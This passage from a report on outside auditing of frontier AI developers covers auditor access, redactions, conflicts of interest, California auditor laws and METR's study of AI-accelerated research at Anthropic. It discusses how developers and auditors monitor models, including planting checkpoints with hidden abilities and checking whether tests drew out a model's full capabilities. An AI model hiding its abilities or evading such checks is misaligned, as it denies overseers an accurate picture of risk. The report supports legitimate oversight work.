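The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee can ask a colleague a question without first getting the company's permission. But a narrow scope isn't always a defect in an audit, since six people with every record for one claim might reach a firmer conclusion than they would with partial access to everything. The restriction on interviews is a bigger problem, because an auditor often learns where to look from someone who wasn't on the interview list.

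### Google, Meta and xAI

These three companies promised outside assessment by signing the White House Accord, but none appears to have announced embedded assessors by late November 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Google and Meta did take part. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after each company had approved which of its non-public information could appear.

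The exercise assessed companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals that don't depend on product launches. It therefore suits monitoring during training better than a pre-release test does. Its weakness is that each company controlled what the public could learn from its private information.

xAI's contribution is harder to judge. METR's *Featured Research* lists it among the companies that have provided access and tokens (free use of models) for METR's work, which could mean much less than letting evaluators see internal systems.

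### Who decides what the public reads

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required outside testers to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI's confidential information included the outputs of any model it hadn't publicly released and anything the tester produced by using that model.

These terms are particularly restrictive for monitoring during training. The definition covers every "snapshot" of a model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. Developers rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training, so under this wording a tester's own score for one would remain confidential even after the finished model came out. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the score would be little use as a warning.

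The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions, and says evaluators it has worked with before have control over their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

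The sides discussed keeping trade secrets from rivals by having company staff observe the evaluators, and by barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But someone who might report a missed test is less likely to do so if a company observer is in the room, so observers could also weaken the audit.

In the Hugging Face investigation, nobody had a veto over the conclusions, but publication was still negotiated. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed,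 but acknowledged that some of their decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in after serious incidents.

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. Suppose an engineer mentions that a test in March took place six weeks late, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not that it concerned a late test.

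OpenAI can also redact the evidence behind one of Apollo's conclusions, although not simply because the finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that this could limit how well Apollo can support its conclusions in public. An auditor can reduce the problem by describing every redaction. For the imaginary Larkfield AI, a note might read:

> Larkfield asked us to remove the number of chips in its main cluster. We used this figure to check for undeclared training runs and our conclusion depends on it, but readers can't repeat our calculation without it. We think Larkfield could have published a rounded figure.

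Readers learn from the note what kind of information is missing, whether the conclusion depends on it, and whether the auditor agreed with the removal. Under Anthropic's agreement, METR could write a similar note without revealing the figure.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

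Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. The researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising concerns. It says an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, the company also says that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. It hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

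Whether or not the three broke the rules, staff will say less to evaluators if they believe they could be fired for it. The researchers warned of this effect on their former colleagues. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI didn't end the relationship and made an agreement with METR in November, but Korbak considers the new terms a retreat from the September pledge.

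A developer could reduce the fear with a written rule about what staff may tell the auditor. At the made-up company, the rule might let anyone discuss test dates, scores and decisions with the auditor in private, and list the few subjects that need approval, such as new training methods. An employee accused of a breach could then point to the rule. METR's October proposals to developers included private interviews with staff.

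### When the company chooses and pays

Even an auditor with full access may hesitate to use it. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies, CalMatters reported.

Other industries have had the same problem. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could shop among rating agencies for the rating they wanted.

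METR takes no money for its assessments, but this removes only part of its conflict of interest, because it can't assess an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place permanently in large banks. But no law stops Anthropic from ending METR's access after a critical report, whereas a bank can't send its examiner away.

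Evaluators sometimes publish unfavourable findings despite the pressure. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that a section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. Anthropic gave METR its broadest access five months later. One case can't show how often evaluators soften or omit findings, because readers see only what evaluators publish.

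### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Regulations there required certain factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

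The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true share was about 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than which auditors were honest. Plants under the new rules also reduced their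 pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

This is strong evidence that choosing and paying your own auditor can corrupt an audit, but the experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect. Paying AI auditors from a pool, but without random assignment or repeat measurements, might achieve much less.

An engineer in Gujarat could settle a dispute by measuring the same chimney again and comparing the reading with a legal limit. AI auditors can recheck dates and recorded scores in a similar way. They can also look for the same clue, a suspicious number of results just below the limit, such as scores of 48 or 49 when the alarm is set at 50. It is much harder to check whether an auditor tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, because a second team that gets a higher score may simply have better engineers.

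An auditor's work is also hard to check when it includes few tests. Larkfield's auditor repeated 12. Rechecking one in five would cover only two or three tests, far too few to tell a careful auditor from a careless one. A regulator would have to recheck nearly all 12 or combine results over several years.

The plants also had a reason to clean up, because the audit reports went to a regulator that could punish them. Under the White House Accord, audit reports go to the company's own board. A reform like Gujarat's might therefore make AI auditors more honest without making developers act on their reports.

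### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Under one of them, AB 1405, anyone in California who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law must be registered from 1 January 2029. Checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework would probably count as such an audit, since SB 53 makes the framework enforceable.

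Under the independence rules Mondaq describes, an auditor can't take the work if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. The report must describe the audit's limitations, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. An auditor that violates the rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the Attorney General.

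These rules would keep the made-up developer's head of safety from auditing her own decisions six months after leaving. The rules Mondaq lists don't mention the reverse case, in which an auditor goes to work for the developer soon after approving its controls. They also let the developer choose and pay its auditor.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher credential for "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and later report each year on their methods, governance and relevant sources of funding. The text is only 1,669 words long (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), so a lot depends on criteria that the state's Government Operations Agency has yet to write.

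The law also gives companies a reason to hire these auditors. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the developer's audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. But this could also encourage developers to look for an undemanding auditor, because even a weak audit would give them something to show the court. A judge would need to look at the audit's scope and the auditor's access before giving the audit much weight.

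In an order on 18 September, Newsom brought forward some deadlines. The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also asked experts to consider placing verification organisations permanently inside AI companies and having them verify the companies' safety filings.

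Another idea under consideration was to have outsiders write the developers' safety plans, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). This might produce stricter plans, but whoever wrote a plan couldn't audit it independently.

### Licences, assignment and shared funding

The experts' November recommendations go further than the two laws. The panel's four members were three professors and a former Google and Twitter executive, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They want California to license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical skill. They also want the state to consider assigning auditors, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat. They recommend extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former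 employees, which could help if a developer retaliates against someone who speaks to an auditor.

A licence lets the state exclude a bad auditor, but a licensed auditor still has a reason to please the company that hires it. Having the state assign auditors weakens that reason, because a developer can't then reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. The state would need to match auditors to the work, since a biology specialist can't check a cyber test, and set a rule for conflicts of interest involving a developer's rivals.

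The panel's proposed surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service, not auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, replace each company's assessors after a set period, and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

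Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The contributions would easily cover the audits, because an audit costs several million dollars a year even at the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe.

Deciding who controls the fund is harder than deciding its size. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, could start it. If developers also influenced which assessors qualified, they could together exclude demanding ones, even though no developer could choose its own assessor. The fund would also need a way to secure access to developers' systems, because paying an evaluator doesn't oblige a developer to grant it.

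Assessors' other business ties can also affect their independence. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it resembles contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but readers shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

### Whether there are enough auditors

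Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some areas unexamined. The Hugging Face investigators had this problem on a smaller scale. They handed much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

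A rough estimate for Larkfield suggests that Krell is right about a whole company but not about every audit. Six people working 220 days a year provide 1,320 working days. The times below are invented, except for the 16 days of effort that the made-up developer itself spent bringing out one checkpoint's abilities.

| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Examine 99 test records, at one day each | 99 |
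| Repeat 12 tests, at eight days each | 96 |
| Plant three checkpoints with hidden abilities | 60 |
| Match computing records to training runs | 60 |
| Interviews and following checkpoints through the company | 60 |
| Write the report and settle redactions | 45 |
| Try to beat the scores in 40 high-stakes tests, at 16 days each | 640 |
| Total | 1,060 |

The team could finish with about 260 days left, but that wouldn't be enough to study alignment seriously as well. METR's six staff at Anthropic may examine risks, incidents and practices of every kind, so they will have to leave some out.

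The six companies that signed the White House Accord would need 36 evaluators, at six per developer. Even that few may be hard to find, because the teams need specialists in biology and cyberattack, and evaluators may not be able to work at two companies at once. Illinois's annual audits will add to the demand from 2028. A shortage would weaken the European code, since it lets developers skip outside evaluators if they can't find any.

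Nobody has published a reliable count of qualified evaluators. More than 200 people signed the September letter calling for standards, but they included researchers who don't do evaluations. The same few organisations work with several developers. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio has assessed both companies' work. A mistake by one evaluator can therefore affect several developers. According to ITPro, errors in Irregular's test set-ups led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

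Accountants and IT auditors without AI expertise could examine most of the test records, match the computing logs, and conduct many of the interviews. AB 1405 already treats licensed accounting firms as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements, so they could enter the field fairly quickly. But the 640 days spent trying to beat Larkfield's scores would require people with the same skills as its engineers.

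## A worked case: measuring and checking how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how far Claude, Anthropic's model, speeds up Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic already measured this in several ways and had published some of the results. METR saw far more internal data than outside testers usually do and reached its own estimate, but it had to publish that estimate without most of its best evidence.

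### Why developers monitor it

If AI speeds up AI research, developers have less time to respond to every other danger. In the earlier example, a developer tested quarterly and needed a month to respond, so with a threshold at 40-hour hacking tasks, it had to set its alarm at 20 hours. If the pace of progress doubles, the length of the tasks the model can complete quadruples over those four months instead of doubling, and the alarm has to drop to 10 hours. A developer that kept the old alarm could find its model well past the threshold before it had finished responding.

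The effect can also compound, because a better model can help build the next one. METR warns that extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly accelerated AI development (from METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

### What Anthropic measures

| Measure | How Anthropic builds it | Result |
|---|---|---|
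| Share of merged code | Counts how much of the code that joins the company's codebase Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Amount of merged code | Compares the code its contributors merge per day with the 2021–2024 average | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Training-code task | Asks a model to make a training program run faster | About 3 times faster, rising to about 52 times within a year |
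| R&D Automation Index | Has its own models rate how far Claude carries out the company's research work; where Claude "leads", people still supervise | Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August |
| Twofold acceleration | Compares the recent pace of capability progress with an earlier pace | Not met, according to a system card in September 2026 |

The automation index has a weakness, since Anthropic's models rate work that Anthropic's models did. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models as raters. An auditor could ask experienced researchers to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings.

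The last measure has the most direct consequences because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

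Anthropic measures progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It plots models' scores against their dates, then compares the slope of a line fitted to the earlier models with the slope for the newer ones. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

### How all of these can be true

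Claude can write 80% of the code while research goes less than twice as fast, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose coding takes 30% of researchers' time and Claude makes 80% of it instant. That removes 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the work, so research goes 1 / (1 − 0.24), or about 1.3, times as fast. If Claude wrote all the code instantly, research would still go only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to remove half of all the work.

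The automation index gives a similar figure. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of people's time and now takes none, research goes 1.35 times as fast. Supervision takes some time, so the real gain would be smaller. The 52-fold result measures how much Claude can improve one program. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already tuned the code they use for real training runs, so that code has less room for improvement.

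Faster research also doesn't speed up the models' progress by the same amount. Suppose half of the progress comes from better methods and half from growth in training compute. If researchers find better methods twice as fast and compute grows as before, total progress is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times the old rate. To double the rate of total progress, researchers would have to find better methods three times as fast.

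The 1.3 figure is based on the assumptions that researchers do the same mix of work as before, that Claude's code needs no extra checking, and that everything besides coding takes as long as it used to. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic, because Claude can also analyse results and suggest experiments. If it halved the time needed for the remaining 76% of the work, research would go 2.6 times as fast.

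The mix of work has probably changed too. If Anthropic merges eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, people are still writing 1.6 times as much as they used to, assuming both figures count the same code. Most of Claude's code is therefore an addition to what people write, not a replacement for it. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could grow eightfold only if coding had originally taken at least seven-eighths of the time. So either the proportions have changed or a typical line of code is now worth less.

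Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concludes from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic. His calculation assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. The result also depends heavily on how much of the work was coding. One standard economic formula raises the growth in code to the power of that share, so output grows 1.9 times if coding was 30% of the work (8^0.3) and 2.8 times if it was half (8^0.5).

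Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One reader, replying to Kwa, suggests that making code easier to produce may let a team try more ideas without finding good ones any more often, so eight times as much code could be only a little more valuable than the original amount. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by about 1.6 times. That estimate predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, so it is probably out of date.

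### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already found problems with Anthropic's evidence on this subject. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

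An alternative to a survey is an experiment in which some programmers work with AI and others work without it. METR (2026) reported in February that such experiments had become hard to run. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer ran several agents at once. Surveys are easier to run, but METR (2026) found that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

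In its new study, METR therefore combined several kinds of evidence. It asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon limit it. Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- past data on training compute and on the efficiency of its training methods;
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
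- code output, staff surveys, and spending on running AI agents, which is close to what California's experts want developers to disclose;
- about 15 interviews, on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones.

Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration also spent a lot of time collecting data and discussing the analysis. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

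The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so press accounts of nearly three months inside the company are about right. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the staff involved added up to only about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly 140 person-days of work, compared with 1,060 in the estimate for the imaginary Larkfield AI.

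The other two press claims also hold up. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This doesn't mean Anthropic removed most of the pages. METR could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions.

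### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI trend. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*, a discussion of METR's graph. That implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

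The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Calculating the index with models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent increase look larger than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the 1.4 figure could understate the real acceleration.

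METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

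If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.7, not 2. METR's estimate of the total ranges so widely that AI's own contribution could easily be more or less than a doubling.

Staff reported much larger gains for themselves. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they said on average the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, someone who prepares an experiment 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run it on.

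METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is one of its most worrying findings but also one of its least certain, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Staff said AI mostly assisted people and didn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change.

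### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

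METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but was giving her own view, and she hadn't seen the unredacted report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the reply of Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding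 up research, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. The policy's threshold is twice the *fastest sustained* rate of progress from before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow during that period, its rate could double from that average without meeting the policy's threshold. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

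The exact ratio should matter less for an early warning, though. A developer that waits for its central estimate to reach 2 has a good chance of acting after the true figure has passed 2. It would avoid this by comparing the alarm threshold with the top of the interval instead, as described earlier. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would then already be a reason to act, because 2.8 is above the threshold.

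### Other explanations for the trend

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, presents the most serious challenge to the idea that AI caused the acceleration. In mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, the best score on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast. OpenAI's models caused almost all of that change. Anthropic's showed no similar increase until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's increase shouldn't be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's increase, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

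Evidence from Epoch AI makes this plausible. On three of four measures of AI progress, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. A company that adopted the new kind of training late could therefore accelerate without much help from AI.

This explanation fits METR's view that factors besides AI played a large part in late 2025. It's harder to tell whether the explanation also holds for 2026. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since late 2025, but outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing causes. For now, there is good reason to believe that Anthropic's progress accelerated, but the public evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is much weaker.

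Another possibility is that Anthropic's models improved in one large jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. thezvi thinks someone could reasonably have argued this from the released models alone, but not after METR added the unreleased ones. These include three that METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. That slope is still a substantial acceleration, but smaller than METR's main estimate.

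Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's further caveat that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a machine can grade. Progress on messier work, such as deciding which research question to pursue, could be slower. METR also says that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

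### The redactions

Anthropic could redact any information in the report that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it saw but couldn't describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, making the risk worse.

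That is a good argument for withholding a training method, but a less convincing one for withholding a forecast or an overall estimate of algorithmic progress, which Anthropic might be able to round or give as a range. Outsiders can't judge Anthropic's choices about what to redact because, according to METR, some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

A lighter review for Anthropic two weeks earlier had no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Counting redactions would favour this review, although its reviewers saw much less. METR's later access agreement allows only limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to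 its models*. McCandlish says the acceleration study was separate from that programme, so the study's redactions aren't a test of the new terms.

### How it compares with an audit

METR set out to measure the pace of Anthropic's research, not to audit the company's procedures. It still did some of an auditor's work.

| Audit step | What METR did | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the criteria | Asked its own questions and named the period it used for comparison | A fixed baseline for the test in Anthropic's policy |
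| Map and test the controls | Reviewed the August risk report's claims about the threshold | Evidence of who receives each new estimate, how soon, and what that person must do |
| Repeat measurements | Fitted the AECI trend in several ways | Its own benchmark runs on the unreleased models |
| Check completeness | Reviewed data on compute, staff and use of AI | A full list of training runs, matched to computing records |
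| Grade the failures | Said that the July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold | A judgement on whether a late warning was a material weakness |
| Write the opinion | Gave ranges, reasons it could be wrong, and the effect of redactions | Evidence that readers can examine |

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part before METR had reached a conclusion. A company may have a good reason to narrow a study, but in an audit, cancelling a check halfway through would count as a restriction on the auditor's work.

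The unreleased models' scores are the most useful to recheck, because much of the argument for a lasting acceleration depends on them and METR took them from Anthropic. If a year's progress were 29 points and the latest model's score were 3 points too high, perhaps because it was trained on similar tasks, the true gain would be 26 points and the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. An auditor could use Anthropic's machines to rerun a random sample of the benchmark tasks on each unreleased model. The auditor would also need to confirm when each model became available to most employees, since the slope depends on those dates as much as on the scores.

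Readers can already check some of the work. They can refit the trend from METR's graph, as dprkay did, or look for the change in released models on the ordinary Epoch index. But they have to trust METR about the causes of the acceleration and the absence of bottlenecks. They also have to trust Anthropic's scores and its choice of what to show METR.

METR disclosed several possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still disputed Anthropic's "less than two", which is some evidence that this pressure didn't decide its conclusions.

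Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, because researchers haven't settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. When experts disagree about what evidence means, a trusted reader can report only one interpretation. Members of METR's team disagreed about how to interpret this evidence, and so did Anthropic's staff.

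A second group could read the full 100 pages without publishing them. thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain the report, by subpoena if necessary. A regulator or another evaluator could also have its own specialists estimate the acceleration from the same evidence before they see METR's answer. If they also arrived at about 2, the public would have a much better reason to believe that figure, and Anthropic's training methods could stay secret.
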